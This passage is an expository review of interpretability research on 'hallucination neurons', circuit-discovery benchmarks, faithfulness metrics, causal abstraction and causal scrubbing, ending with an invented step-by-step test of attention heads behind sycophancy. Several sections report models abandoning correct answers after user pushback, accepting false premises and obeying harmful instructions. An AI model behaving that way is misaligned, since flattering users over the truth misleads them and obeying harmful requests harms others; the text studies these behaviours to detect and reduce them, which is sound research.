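The numerator is the length of the vector gₖwₖ that the neuron adds to the residual stream, and |M| is the length of the whole MLP's output. The abbreviation stands for "cumulative errors of tail truncation" and comes from research on making models faster. *ReLU² Wins* (Zhang, Song and colleagues, 2024) used it to measure the error from skipping all neurons with small outputs. In LLaMA-2-7B, skipping the weakest 70 percent of neurons gave an error only 0.2 times as long as the full output.

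The single-neuron version can exceed 1, although *H-Neurons* describes it as a fraction of the information flow. For example, if two neurons add (3, 4) and (−3, 0), the layer's output is (0, 4). Dividing the length of each neuron's contribution by the length of the output gives scores of 5/4 = 1.25 and 3/4 = 0.75. The measure also ignores the direction in which a neuron writes and whether later layers use what it writes, so a neuron can have a high score and no effect on the answer.

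The researchers averaged each neuron's score over the answer tokens of a response, and separately over its other tokens. They trained a linear classifier on these averages to output 1 for the answer tokens of wrong responses and 0 for everything else. These labels discourage the classifier from picking neurons that respond to any answer, right or wrong. A penalty of λ Σ|θₖ| in the training objective, where θₖ is the weight on neuron k, sets most weights to exactly zero. The neurons left with positive weights are the "H-neurons". Judging by the reported proportions, there were about 9 in Llama-3.1-8B and about 160 in Mistral-7B, which has the same number of neurons.

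The team chose λ to maximise the sum of the classifier's accuracy and the model's TriviaQA performance with the selected neurons suppressed. If suppression leaves TriviaQA performance intact, this choice is part of the reason.

### Detection in six models

For comparison, the researchers trained classifiers on equal numbers of randomly chosen neurons. The table gives the accuracy of both sets of classifiers for three of the six models.

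| Model | TriviaQA, selected / random (%) | Biomedical questions (%) | Invented entities (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 83.6 / 65.2 | 72.0 / 61.8 | 95.9 / 58.2 |
| Mistral-7B | 78.4 / 61.7 | 75.5 / 59.4 | 91.1 / 80.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 70.1 / 56.1 | 66.0 / 52.9 | 43.1 / 50.6 |

On questions about real things, the selected neurons beat random ones by 7 to 20 percentage points in all six models. The last column covers questions about things that don't exist, such as a medicine called "volor pri octacap". On these questions, the selected neurons of Llama-3.1-8B did worse than random ones, although the paper describes the advantage as consistent across all models and settings.

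This failure may come from the classifier's threshold. If strange questions raise or lower all the scores, a fixed threshold will misclassify many responses even if hallucinations still score higher than honest replies. AUROC would help check this because it doesn't depend on a threshold, but the paper reports only accuracy for this test. Mistral's result has a different weakness: random neurons already reached 80.9 percent accuracy. An honest reply to such a question probably says that the thing it asks about doesn't exist, so a detector may only need to distinguish a denial from an answer.

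### Scaling the neurons changes compliance

The Tsinghua team then multiplied the selected neurons' activations by factors from 0 to 3. They expected this to affect over-compliance, their term for a tendency to satisfy a request at the expense of truth or safety. On this view, a model invents an answer for the same reason it gives in to a user who objects.

They tested four kinds of compliance: accepting a false premise (such as a question about cats' feathers), adopting false claims from a supplied text, abandoning a right answer after "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" (sycophancy), and obeying harmful instructions. Compliance generally rose with the scaling factor, with an average slope of about 3.0 in the three smaller models and 2.4 in the three larger ones. If these are percentage points per unit, raising the factor from 0 (neurons removed) to 3 (activations tripled) increased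 compliance by roughly 9 points in the smaller models and 7 in the larger ones. In Gemma-3-4B, however, sycophancy rose and then fell.

None of the four tests measures how often a model gets facts wrong when nobody misleads it. In the test with false texts, the prompt asks the model to answer from the text, so a "compliant" model is following its instructions. The paper also reports no random-neuron control for scaling, although it reports one for detection. Tripling the activations of any set of active neurons might make a model less able to keep a correct answer when challenged. Suppressing the neurons reduces compliance, which is harder to explain as damage, but this result also needs a comparison with random neurons.

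Classifiers from the chat models also detected errors in the corresponding base models, with an AUROC above 0.86 on TriviaQA for the Mistral models. The researchers conclude that the neurons arise in pre-training. This makes "compliance" a less obvious description of what they represent, since base models have not yet been trained to follow instructions. The neurons might respond to something simpler, such as uncertainty about the next word.

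### Transfer between domains

In *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, Vaddi and Vaddi (2026) trained such classifiers in six domains: general knowledge, law, finance, science, moral judgement and computer code. They used five models with 3 to 8 billion weights and tested every classifier on every domain. The average AUROC was 0.783 in the domain a classifier was trained on and 0.563 in the other domains. They conclude that hallucination involves different neurons for different kinds of knowledge.

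Some classifiers did much worse than guessing. In one model, a classifier trained on code had an AUROC of 0.210 on moral judgements. Vaddi and Vaddi interpret this as opposite hallucination signals in the two domains, but the answer format could be a simpler explanation, since both tasks have only two possible answers. If the model's errors on code are mostly "yes" and its errors on moral questions are mostly "no", a neuron that promotes "yes" will predict errors on code and correct answers on moral questions. Several other tasks also require a choice from a short list, where a wrong choice is a hallucination only in a loose sense.

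*Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (September 2026) supports this reading. It changed only the topic and kept the task the same, with short factual answers. A classifier trained on TriviaQA with Gemma 3 4B reached an AUROC of 0.868 on biomedical questions, higher than the 0.811 it reached on TriviaQA itself. A classifier trained on biomedical questions reached only 0.626 on TriviaQA, so the topic still matters.

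The choice of neurons was unstable in both studies. Vaddi and Vaddi retrained each classifier with five random seeds and measured the overlap between the selected sets by dividing the number of shared neurons by the number of distinct neurons across both sets. The average overlap was 0.467, so two sets of 100 neurons would share about 64. In *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, 19 of the 22 selected neurons had a correlation above 0.7 with a neuron that had not been selected.

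The penalty explains much of this. If two neurons always have the same score, the classifier can put a weight of 1 on either, or 0.5 on both, and |θ₁| + |θ₂| is 1 in every case. Small random differences in the data then determine which neuron it keeps. A penalty on squared weights would favour splitting the weight between them, since 0.5² + 0.5² is 0.5, while 1² is 1. In the study, switching to that penalty left at most a quarter of the original neurons among the highest-ranked.

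### Attempts to reduce factual errors

Vaddi and Vaddi also set the selected neurons' activations to zero in three models, on 200 new questions per domain. The hallucination rate rose by 0.0019, a net increase of about 7 hallucinated answers in 3,600. Tripling the activations had a similarly small effect, as did scaling those of random neurons.

In *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, zeroing nine selected neurons in Gemma 3 4B lowered accuracy on TriviaQA from 49.6 to 47.2 percent instead of raising it. Zeroing random neurons from the same layers gave 48.2 percent. The reported p-value (below 0.001) compares zeroing the selected neurons with no intervention, so it doesn't show that they matter more than random ones. The study also counted every refusal as a wrong answer, so accuracy could have fallen because zeroing the neurons made the model answer "I don't know" more often,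 as the over-compliance account predicts.

In *Readable but Not Controllable* (July 2026), Vankadaru, Matthews and colleagues used medical questions to train probes on the neurons of one layer at a time, in three medical models and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. At the best layer, the AUROC ranged from 0.767 in PMC-LLaMA to 0.863 in Llama. Selected neurons did better than random ones only in sets of fewer than about 50. In sets of about 300 or more, random neurons did as well as selected ones, and probes on 500 random neurons outperformed probes on the whole layer in every model.

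These figures pool four datasets with very different error rates, which makes them hard to interpret. One of the medical models, Meditron, was wrong on 74 percent of one set of exam questions but on only 5 percent of a set of automatically generated questions about research papers. The published counts imply that a detector using only the dataset a question came from would have an AUROC of 0.77 for Meditron, compared with 0.80 for the probe. When the researchers trained and tested Meditron's probe on each of two exam sets separately, it reached only 0.58 and 0.61. A few hundred random neurons can easily distinguish exam questions from questions about research papers, which may be why random sets did so well. The problem is smaller for Llama, where the dataset alone would give 0.67 and the probe reached 0.86.

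Vankadaru and colleagues then steered the models at the layer with the best detection. Changing the selected neurons shifted the output by 0.012 on their measure, compared with 0.008 for random neurons. The 95 percent confidence interval for the difference just included zero. None of the 16 combinations of model and dataset showed a significant advantage for targeted steering, but some of these tests had little chance of detecting one because fewer than 50 of the held-out answers were wrong. The shifts were also tiny for both kinds of neuron, and stronger steering within the tested range didn't help. Including an intervention known to change the answers would have helped check that the test could detect a change.

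Detection and intervention also disagree for directions. In *Detection Without Correction*, Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026) steered seven models along directions that predicted errors on TriviaQA. Steering corrected no wrong answers at any of the six strengths they tried. This is suspicious, because any real disturbance should correct an occasional answer by luck. They steered at only one layer and one token position, so the intervention may have been too weak to change much.

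### A positive result for invented citations

The best evidence for control of factual errors comes from *Where Fake Citations Are Made* (Chen, Quan and colleagues, 2026). In April 2026, they asked Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct for references from memory and checked each field, such as the title or the authors, against a database and the web. Probes trained to detect errors in one field performed close to chance on the others, so they selected neurons separately for each field. To make the selection more stable, they combined both kinds of penalty, repeated the fit on 20 random halves of the data, and kept only neurons selected in more than 60 percent of the fits.

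For each field, the table gives the share of references in which that field was correct when the researchers changed the field's own neurons. DOIs are permanent identifiers for published papers.

| Field (neurons) | Unchanged (%) | Set to zero (%) | Multiplied by 4 (%) | Random neurons set to zero (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Title (224) | 76.3 | 82.8 | 4.7 | 59.9 |
| Authors (78) | 17.5 | 23.7 | 8.5 | 15.3 |
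| Year (129) | 48.5 | 46.5 | 27.7 | 40.8 |
| Venue (51) | 41.2 | 35.1 | 31.6 | 35.2 |
| DOI (30) | 54.6 | 55.2 | 38.1 | 49.1 |

Suppressing the selected neurons improved accuracy by about 6 points for titles and authors, hardly changed it for DOIs, and lowered it for years and venues. Each condition covered only about 100 references, so a difference of 6 points is roughly one standard error. Suppressing the selected neurons gave better results than suppressing random ones in four of the five fields (p = 0.062), but the random baseline was oddly low, which makes the selected neurons look better. Removing at most 224 random neurons out of 1.77 million lowered title accuracy by 16 points, whereas random removal had almost no effect in the experiments by Vaddi and Vaddi.

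Amplification had much larger effects, but Chen and colleagues didn't amplify random neurons for comparison. Multiplying the title neurons' activations by four also reduced the share of correct author lists to zero and the share of correct DOIs to 2.4 percent, which looks like general damage. The evidence for the DOI neurons is more convincing, because amplifying them made DOIs worse while years and venues improved by 9 and 11 points.

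### Choosing neurons by their effect

An alternative is to choose neurons by their effect on the output rather than by how well they predict errors. Wu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *CANS*, did this in October 2026. They gave every neuron its own scaling factor:

αₖ = 1 + c · rₖ / (Fₖ + λ)

Here rₖ is a gradient that estimates how scaling neuron k changes the log-probability of the desired words. Fₖ measures how strongly scaling the neuron disturbs the model's output on ordinary text, c sets the overall strength, and the constant λ prevents extreme values when Fₖ is small. If two neurons have the same rₖ, the one with the smaller Fₖ gets the larger change.

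In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, this reduced the hallucination rate on the TruthfulQA benchmark from 17.75 to 0.75 percent, and average scores on general tests fell by only 0.06 points. Neurons in a model of this size can therefore control at least one kind of false answer. The desired words came from answers in the same benchmark, so the effect on other questions may be smaller. The method sets hundreds of thousands of numbers from data, much as training does, so its success doesn't show that hallucinations normally originate in the neurons it changes most.

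### Which difference explains the conflict?

The results most likely differ because the tests measure different behaviours. In the compliance tests, a model can improve its score by rejecting a premise or standing by an answer it already knows. In most of the tests that found no control, it can improve only by producing the right fact, and scaling neurons can't supply a fact the model never learned. Suppressing a tendency to answer no matter what should make the model refuse more often, but those tests give no credit for refusals.

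The number of neurons explains less, since the Tsinghua team reported effects on compliance with about 9 neurons in Llama-3.1-8B, while Vaddi and Vaddi sometimes selected more than 100 and found no effect on errors. Model size is also a poor explanation. The citation study used a larger model than the replications that found no control, but in *H-Neurons* smaller models responded more strongly to scaling the neurons' activations.

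The choice of layer could explain the medical result, because Vankadaru and colleagues changed one layer at a time and later layers may have compensated. Vaddi and Vaddi scaled neurons throughout the model, so the choice of layer can't explain their result. The domain can't be the main reason either, since suppression failed to improve accuracy even on TriviaQA, the dataset used to find the original neurons.

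There may also be no conflict to explain. Scaling any active neurons might change compliance in the same way, and without a random control we can't rule this out.

### An experiment to decide it

One experiment could separate these possibilities. A researcher would select neurons in Mistral-7B by the original method and set aside TriviaQA questions that the model always gets right or always gets wrong. The prompt would allow the model to say it doesn't know. The researcher would scale the neurons by 0, 0.5, 1, 2 and 3, and count right answers, wrong answers and refusals separately. They would also run the false-premise and "are you sure?" tests at each scale.

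The control would be at least 100 random sets of neurons with the same number per layer and similar average CETT scores, scaled by the same factors. Neurons with similar scores write vectors of similar relative length, so the comparison would account for the size of the disturbance.

If the neurons drive over-compliance, suppressing them should turn wrong answers into refusals, leave most right answers unchanged, and reduce compliance on the other tests more than suppressing the random sets does. If they interfere with recalling facts, suppressing them should turn wrong answers into right ones. If suppressing them has no more effect than suppressing the random sets on any test, they predict hallucinations but don't cause them, and the original scaling results were probably a side effect of disturbing the model.

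## Testing the methods on known mechanisms, and the problem of rival explanations

Nobody knows in advance which neurons, if any, make a model hallucinate, so researchers who disagree about them can't check their methods against the right answer. They can check their methods on a model whose mechanism they designed. Even a method that passes this test may leave several explanations that fit a model equally well.

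### Models with a known mechanism

Tracr, a compiler that Lindner and colleagues introduced in 2023, turns a short program into the weights of a transformer. The program is written in RASP, a language whose operations correspond to what attention heads and MLPs can do. One standard example reverses a sequence, and another computes what proportion of the tokens are "x". Because the weights come from the program rather than from training, the researcher knows which part of the model carries out each step. A compiled model can also expose a programming error like the one Huang found, because ablating an unused head should not change the output if the ablation code is correct.

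Compiled weights look very different from trained ones, so the models in InterpBench, a 2024 collection, are trained instead. The researchers swap activations between inputs. They train each model to change its output as the intended circuit would when the swap is inside that circuit, and to keep its output the same when the swap is outside it.

*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) trained a model of this kind on the indirect-object task that Wang and colleagues studied in GPT-2. It used AUROC to measure how well each method ranked connections inside the planted circuit above those outside it. It also tested the methods on ordinary models, where the right circuit is unknown, with CMD, a score that measures the distance between circuit and model.

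| Method | Planted circuit, AUROC (higher is better) | GPT-2 small, CMD (lower is better) | Qwen-2.5 0.5B, CMD | Llama-3.1 8B, CMD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| Exact patching of each connection | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.49 | not run |
| Attribution patching of connections | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.01 |
| The same with integrated gradients over activations | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
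| Attribution patching of whole heads and MLPs | 0.30 | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.29 |
| Similarity of vectors, no intervention | 0.71 | 0.42 | 0.69 | 0.83 |

On the planted circuit, exact patching did worse than random scores and worse than attribution patching, which only approximates it. Mueller and colleagues suggest that they may have used too few examples, because exact patching is slow. They also note that exact patching tests one connection at a time and can miss joint effects, but attribution patching has the same limitation, so this can't explain the gap between the two. Small differences in the first column mean little in any case, because random scores should average 0.5 and here they came out at 0.44.

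The last method includes a connection if the sender's output resembles the receiver's input. Its results also differed between the two kinds of test, as it did fairly well on the planted circuit but worse than random on Llama.

### MIB's two tracks

MIB is a shared benchmark with fixed prompts, fixed counterfactual prompts and a hidden test set. Its tasks are indirect objects, arithmetic, simple multiple-choice questions about colours, and school science questions. In the first track, a method ranks a model's connections, and the benchmark builds circuits of increasing size from the ranking. It scores each circuit's faithfulness f with the formula that Marks and colleagues used, so f is 1 for a circuit that matches the full model. With k as the circuit's share of all connections, the two summary scores are

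CPR = ∫₀¹ f(k) dk,  CMD = ∫₀¹ |1 − f(k)| dk

Circuits score best on CPR when they favour the right answer as strongly as possible, and best on CMD when they favour it exactly as strongly as the model does.

The random score of about 0.75 follows from how the benchmark estimates the integral. The largest partial circuit it tests has half the model's connections. If every partial circuit fails completely, the area is 0.5 up to that point, plus 0.25 under the straight line from there to the full model. By the same arithmetic, a method could fail at every size below half a percent, succeed from 1 percent upwards, and still score below 0.01. A nearly perfect CMD is therefore weak evidence that a method works for circuits small enough for a person to read.

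On average, attribution patching with integrated gradients over the *inputs* did best on the two measures. In a later competition on the same benchmark (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025, *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*), averaging four methods raised the best CPR on GPT-2 from 2.30 to 2.43. A circuit's CPR can exceed 1 if it leaves out parts that oppose the right answer, so CPR is useful for finding helpful parts, but a high score doesn't mean that the circuit behaves like the model. Another entry dropped connections whose effect changed sign between samples of the data. By CMD, it matched or beat the earlier methods on most tasks but did worse on multiple-choice questions with Llama, scoring 0.45 compared with 0.09 for plain attribution patching. Arad and colleagues found no clear winner. According to Arora and colleagues, RelP has since become the best attribution method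 on MIB.

The second track tests whether a method can find a variable, such as the carried digit in addition. Adding 17 and 25 involves carrying a 1, while adding 30 and 47 involves no carry. If a researcher copies only the carried digit from the second problem into the first, the answer should change from 42 to 32. The score, interchange intervention accuracy, is the share of such swaps after which the model gives the answer that the hypothesised algorithm predicts. The table gives this score for Llama-3.1 8B, as a percentage averaged over layers.

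| What the researcher swaps | Position of the right option | Country of a city | Carried digit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directions trained on the variable | 77 | 58 | 54 |
| Selected entries of the activation vector | 66 | 53 | 47 |
| Selected sparse autoencoder latents | 58 | 50 | 38 |
| The whole vector | 46 | 47 | 35 |

Distributed alignment search uses gradient descent to find directions that have the predicted effect when swapped. It has an advantage because it is the only method that builds its directions for the variable being tested. The latents did no better than the vector's own entries, even though those entries have no special role in the residual stream. Latents have succeeded in circuits, but there a method can combine many of them across layers, so the two results conflict less than they seem to.

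The low scores for the carried digit are ambiguous because Llama may not compute one. Without a planted variable, the benchmark can't show whether the method failed or the hypothesis was wrong.

### How the ablation changes the score

*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* lists six choices that a researcher makes when testing a circuit:

- the size of the parts, such as heads or neurons
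- whether to ablate a part's whole output, one connection or one complete path
- the replacement value
- the token positions
- whether to damage a clean run or repair a corrupted one
- whether to change the circuit or everything outside it

The paper compares seven earlier studies and finds that no two made the same six choices, and that scores depend heavily on those choices.

Researchers can test whether a circuit is enough to produce a behaviour by inserting clean activations for the circuit into a corrupted run, or corrupted activations for everything else into a clean run. Only the second method ensures that information about the clean prompt travels through the circuit alone. Wang and colleagues specified their indirect-object circuit by its connections but tested it by ablating whole heads, so the remaining heads could still exchange information through connections outside the circuit.

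The choice of replacement also changes what the circuit has to do. If the second prompt swaps one of the names for a random one, the task becomes choosing the right name over a random name. *CircuitKIT* (2026) notes that a different ablation can also reverse the ranking of discovery methods. In MIB, attribution patching on GPT-2 had a CMD of 0.03 with values from the paired prompt and 0.29 with average values. The final test also used values from the paired prompt, which favours the version that used them for discovery. On the planted circuit, where the score doesn't depend on an ablation, average values did slightly better (0.78 against 0.73).

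A faithfulness score is meaningful only if we know which ablation was used to compute it, and two circuits can be compared fairly only under the same ablation.

### Statistical tests of six circuits

Faithfulness scores have no set threshold for success. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, replaced the scores with three strict tests.

- **Equivalence:** the circuit and the full model should outperform each other about equally often.
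- **Independence:** once the circuit is ablated, the rest of the model's score on a prompt should be unrelated to the full model's score.
- **Minimality:** removing any connection from the circuit should matter more than removing a random connection that the researchers had added to it.

The tests were applied to two Tracr models and four circuits that researchers had found in trained transformers. One of these circuits completes "The war lasted from the year 1973 to the year 19" with a later year, and another predicts the next variable name in a description of a Python function.

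| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracr, reversal | passed | passed | passed |
| Tracr, proportion | passed | passed | passed |
| Induction | failed | passed | passed |
| Variable names | failed | failed | passed |
| Indirect objects | failed | failed | failed |
| Later years | failed | failed | failed |

None of the four discovered circuits passed all three tests. The equivalence test counts only whether the circuit or the full model does better on each prompt, not by how much. A circuit whose logit difference is 0.01 too low on every prompt would therefore fail, while one that is 3 too high on half the prompts and 3 too low on the rest would pass. A circuit passes the first two tests if there is no clear evidence of a violation, and Shi and colleagues didn't measure how often these tests miss one.

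Comparisons with random circuits were more favourable. The indirect-object and later-years circuits were more faithful than most random circuits containing 90 percent of the model. But both included unnecessary connections, since the researchers could remove about 20 percent of the first circuit and 50 percent of the second with little loss.

One result again depended on the replacement value. Ablating the *whole* model did less damage than ablating either of these two circuits when the replacement activations came from a prompt with different key words, but not when they were zeros. This may be because replacing everything reproduces the model's normal state on the other prompt, whereas replacing only the circuit mixes activations from two prompts.

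### Thousands of explanations for one small network

A circuit could pass every such test and have rivals that also pass. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, counted the rivals in networks small enough to search exhaustively. Their main example has two inputs, A and B, two hidden layers of three neurons each, and one output. They trained it to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one input is 1.

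They first searched for circuits by running every possible subnetwork without the rest of the network, and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly. For each circuit, they then looked for ways to label every neuron as a logic gate, such as AND or OR, so that the labels fitted the activations and each other. They found an average of 535.8 ways per circuit, or about 45,500 explanations in total.

A simpler, invented network helps to explain why one neuron can have several labels. It has two hidden neurons and the output

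XOR = h₁ − 2h₂, with h₁ = A + B and h₂ = max(0, A + B − 1)

The activation of h₁ is 0, 1 or 2. h₁ is an OR gate if a researcher counts both 1 and 2 as "on", and an AND gate if only 2 counts. The labels of later neurons rule out some choices, but with six hidden neurons many combinations can remain.

Méloux and colleagues also worked in the opposite direction, starting from two algorithms for XOR and searching for groups of neurons that matched each algorithm's intermediate steps when activations were swapped between inputs. They found perfect matches for both algorithms, 159 in total.

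The number of explanations grew quickly with the size of the network. With two neurons per hidden layer, the median was 38 explanations from the circuit search and 8 from the algorithm search. With five neurons per layer, the medians were 910,000 and 3,700. No network had just one circuit explanation, and fewer than 2 percent had just one match from the algorithm search.

Some of these rival explanations exist because the tests are weak. A subnetwork that can do the task on its own may play no part in the complete network, as with the pruned circuits in models whose weights are mostly zero. The matches from the algorithm search are harder to dismiss because they pass an intervention test, but XOR has only four inputs, ignoring noise, so there are few distinct swaps to try.

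### Flexible maps can fit any algorithm

The algorithm search compared neurons directly. Distributed alignment search is more general because it applies a map φ to the activations, swaps some of the resulting coordinates, and maps the result back with φ⁻¹. The map is usually a rotation, but the underlying theory, causal abstraction, allows any reversible map.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that this freedom makes the test empty. For any network and any algorithm, there is a map under which every swap has the predicted effect, given five assumptions:

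1. The possible inputs are countable, as texts are.
2. Different inputs always produce different activations, in every layer.
3. In every layer, some activation leads to each possible output.
4. The network has enough layers and neurons to match the algorithm's steps in order.
5. The network solves the task.

The argument relies mainly on the second and third assumptions. If the activations identify the input, a flexible enough map can in effect look up what the algorithm would do with it. Since some activation produces each output, the map can then choose one that gives the predicted answer. The network only has to preserve the input and respond to the chosen activation, because the map does the computing. A probe with many hidden units can memorise arbitrary labels in much the same way.

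Sutter and colleagues tested this on the indirect-object task with Pythia models of 31 to 410 million weights. A flexible map reached an interchange intervention accuracy of 100 percent even when the models had random weights and couldn't do the task. Linear maps came close to that accuracy only on the fully trained model.

The claim regains content if researchers restrict φ to linear maps, but this requires a substantial assumption, the linear representation hypothesis. According to *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025), nobody had yet found a nonlinear representation of a causal variable in a pretrained large language model, though some small networks have them. Researchers who allow only linear maps would miss any nonlinear representations that exist, and they can't solve this by allowing arbitrary maps, because they would then find such representations everywhere.

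Testing the maps on new data provides a partial check. The flexible maps failed when the test sentences contained names that weren't in the training sentences. The proof guarantees that a suitable map exists, but not that training on limited data can find one that works on new inputs. The winning entries in the second track of the 2025 competition added a nonlinear function during training and raised the average score for countries in Llama from 58 to 70 percent. Arad and colleagues warn that such methods need more controls, for the reason Sutter and colleagues give.

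*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, November 2026) argued that linear maps can mislead too. In a hypothetical model, one direction, n, controls whether the next verb is singular (−1) or plural (+1). Another direction, g, is −3 for "man" and +3 for "woman" and has no effect on the verb. Suppose we patch from "The woman next to the counter" into "The man next to the counter" along the diagonal between g and n. The two activations differ by 6 in g and 0 in n, so the part of the difference along the diagonal is 3 in each. The patch therefore raises n from −1 to 2, and the model writes "are". This makes the subject's gender seem to control the verb's number, although the model never uses gender that way.

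The model normally uses the direction n, unlike the corresponding direction in the illusion that Makelov and colleagues described. *Parasite Features* reports that distributed alignment search found such false variables in real models, for grammatical agreement and two-digit addition, when it used linear maps only slightly more flexible than rotations.

### Causal scrubbing

Researchers at Redwood Research proposed a stricter test, causal scrubbing, in 2022. It changes everything except the information a part supposedly carries and checks whether the output stays the same, whereas ordinary patching changes that information and checks whether the output changes.

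Suppose the hypothesis is that a head tells later layers which option the user suggested, and nothing else.

1. Take a conversation in which the user suggests (B), hydrogen.
2. Find another conversation, on a different question, in which the user also suggests (B).
3. Replace the head's output with its output from the second conversation. According to the hypothesis, this should make no difference.
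4. Replace the parts that the hypothesis calls irrelevant with their values from random conversations.
5. Repeat this for many conversations and measure how much of the original preference for (B) remains.

If the head also transmits how confident the user sounded, the preference should change and the hypothesis fails. The full method makes a separate replacement for every path through the model, so the parts of the circuit receive values from different texts that share only the properties the hypothesis mentions.

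The same idea can distinguish between the two labels for h₁ in the invented XOR network. If h₁ is an OR gate, its values 1 and 2 should be interchangeable. Swapping them never moves the output across 0.5, so the OR label passes the test. If h₁ is an AND gate, 0 and 1 should be interchangeable, but swapping them turns right answers into wrong ones.

Causal scrubbing has two drawbacks. A hypothesis under which every detail of the input matters allows no swaps, so it passes automatically. A good score is therefore stronger evidence when the hypothesis allows many swaps. The number of paths also grows exponentially with depth. In a 12-layer model, a path can go through or skip each of the 24 attention and MLP blocks, which gives 2²⁴ paths (almost 17 million) even without separating the heads. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* calls the approach often intractable and leaves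 it out of its experiments.

### Does an explanation have to be unique?

Méloux and colleagues discuss a pragmatic reply to their own result, which is that an explanation may only need to predict what a model does, including after interventions, or help people control it. On this view, if two explanations do this equally well, either is good enough. Wu, Geiger and colleagues gave a similar defence in the dispute over the subspace illusion.

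This reply is convincing only for interventions like those already tested. For example, the two pronoun rules in the models with mostly zero weights agreed on every sentence used for pruning, but anyone relying on the wrong rule would have made a wrong prediction on the first sentence with two women. Rival explanations of a language model will often make different predictions for some prompt or ablation, and the practical response is to look for such a case.

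Another reply is that science tolerates rival descriptions, such as two formulations of classical mechanics that assume different basic quantities and predict the same results. But many of the rival explanations of XOR put the same step in different neurons, so a researcher can try to distinguish them by ablating those neurons separately.

Choosing the simplest explanation didn't narrow the candidates to one in these networks. Méloux and colleagues think it is more promising to require that an explanation account for all of a network's states and justify every part it leaves out, or to combine several kinds of evidence.

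### From planted models to large ones

The proof by Sutter and colleagues doesn't depend on model size, so the problem it identifies applies to large models wherever its assumptions hold. They also show that, ignoring rounding, the second assumption almost certainly holds for transformers with random starting weights.

The counts from small networks don't carry over so directly. Networks with more neurons had more explanations, but training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, up to about four gates. A large language model has far more neurons and far more tasks, and we can't tell from these experiments which effect is stronger. Méloux and colleagues found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers of a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, so realistic data don't remove the problem, though those layers were tiny.

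A method must at least succeed on planted circuits. Researchers know which components belong to such a circuit, and they build it so that the rest of the model has no effect on the task. By contrast, GPT-2's indirect-object circuit has backup heads, heads that oppose the answer, and MLPs whose role remains unclear. The results of Shi and colleagues fit this difference. The compiled circuits passed every test, two circuits from small trained transformers passed some, and the two from GPT-2 passed none.

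If a method fails on a planted circuit, researchers have reason to check its settings before trusting it elsewhere. However, exact patching failed on the planted circuit yet scored best on GPT-2. A planted circuit with backup heads, in a model that also does unrelated tasks, would better test methods meant for large models.

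## A test of a new hypothesis, step by step

Genadi and colleagues observed that the heads most predictive of sycophancy attend more to the user's words of disagreement just before the model gives its second answer. The example below tests a hypothesis that such an observation might suggest. The model, heads and results are invented, except where a source is named.

The hypothesis is that three attention heads in a chat model, 11.4, 13.20 and 14.7 (numbered by layer and head), make the model abandon a correct answer when the user replies "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" The model has 32 layers of 32 heads each.

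### Fixing the behaviour, the measure and the prompts

The researcher first decides what counts as giving in. The model has correctly answered a question with four options, and the user objects. The prompt ends with the start of the model's second reply, "I believe the answer is (", as in the prompts of Chen and colleagues, so the next token is the answer letter. The researcher measures the probability that this letter is wrong, counting only the four options. Unlike accuracy, this measure is continuous. However, damage to the model can look like giving in, because a model damaged so badly that it guesses at random would score 0.75.

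The model should know the answers to the questions. Chen and colleagues kept a question only if the model answered it correctly and still did so after they swapped the letters, or the texts, of the right option and each wrong one. They also dropped every question on which the model didn't give in, so their starting rate was 100 percent. Keeping those questions gives a better estimate of how much the heads matter, because a rate of 100 percent can only fall, even if the intervention just adds noise. In the example, 400 questions remain, and the average probability of giving in is 0.60.

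Each question gets a contrast pair. In one conversation the user objects, and in the other the user makes a neutral remark with the same number of tokens, such as a request to repeat the answer. Chen and colleagues tested "are you sure?" by comparing the model's second answer with its first, but the prompts for those two answers also differ by a whole turn of conversation.

A third version helps to exclude heads that fetch the answer whatever it is. The researcher swaps the letters of the right option and a wrong one, so the right letter changes even though the user states no opinion. When Chen and colleagues did this in Llama, the effects of late heads correlated strongly with their effects when the user stated an opinion (r = 0.85). The correlation was weak for earlier heads (r = 0.26), which helped to identify the heads that respond to the opinion.

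Finally, the researcher randomly splits the questions into two halves of 200, keeping all versions of a question in the same half. Otherwise, the test half would contain questions already used to choose the heads.

### Choosing the heads on one half

The researcher uses attribution patching on the first half to reduce the 1,024 heads to a shortlist, then patches each shortlisted head's output from the neutral conversation into the one with the objection. The three heads in the hypothesis have the largest effects, and the researcher does not change the list of these three heads afterwards.

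The ranking of heads may depend on how the data is split. In Huang's experiment on GPT-2 small, all 144 heads ranked almost identically by effect on both halves (rank correlation 0.974), but Huang tried only one split. Repeating the selection on several random halves would show whether the same three heads rank highest each time.

The top-ranked heads can still have little effect. In *Gotta Catch them all*, ablating the top ten heads together had only 1.6 to 4.4 percent of the effect of ablating the full layer. The size of their joint effect therefore needs a separate test.

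### Necessity and sufficiency on the other half

On the second half, the researcher ablates the three heads together by giving them the outputs they had in the neutral conversation, inserted before the output matrix mixes the heads. The average probability of giving in falls from 0.60 to 0.24. Barez and colleagues define necessity as the share of the behaviour that disappears:

necessity = 1 − (average with the heads ablated) / (average in the intact model) = 1 − 0.24 / 0.60 = 0.6

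Sufficiency is the share that remains when only the three heads are active:

sufficiency = (average with everything else ablated) / (average in the intact model) = 0.30 / 0.60 = 0.5

For the second score, every *other* head is set to its neutral output, while the MLPs recompute. Only attention moves information between positions, so information about the objection can now reach the last position only through the three heads.

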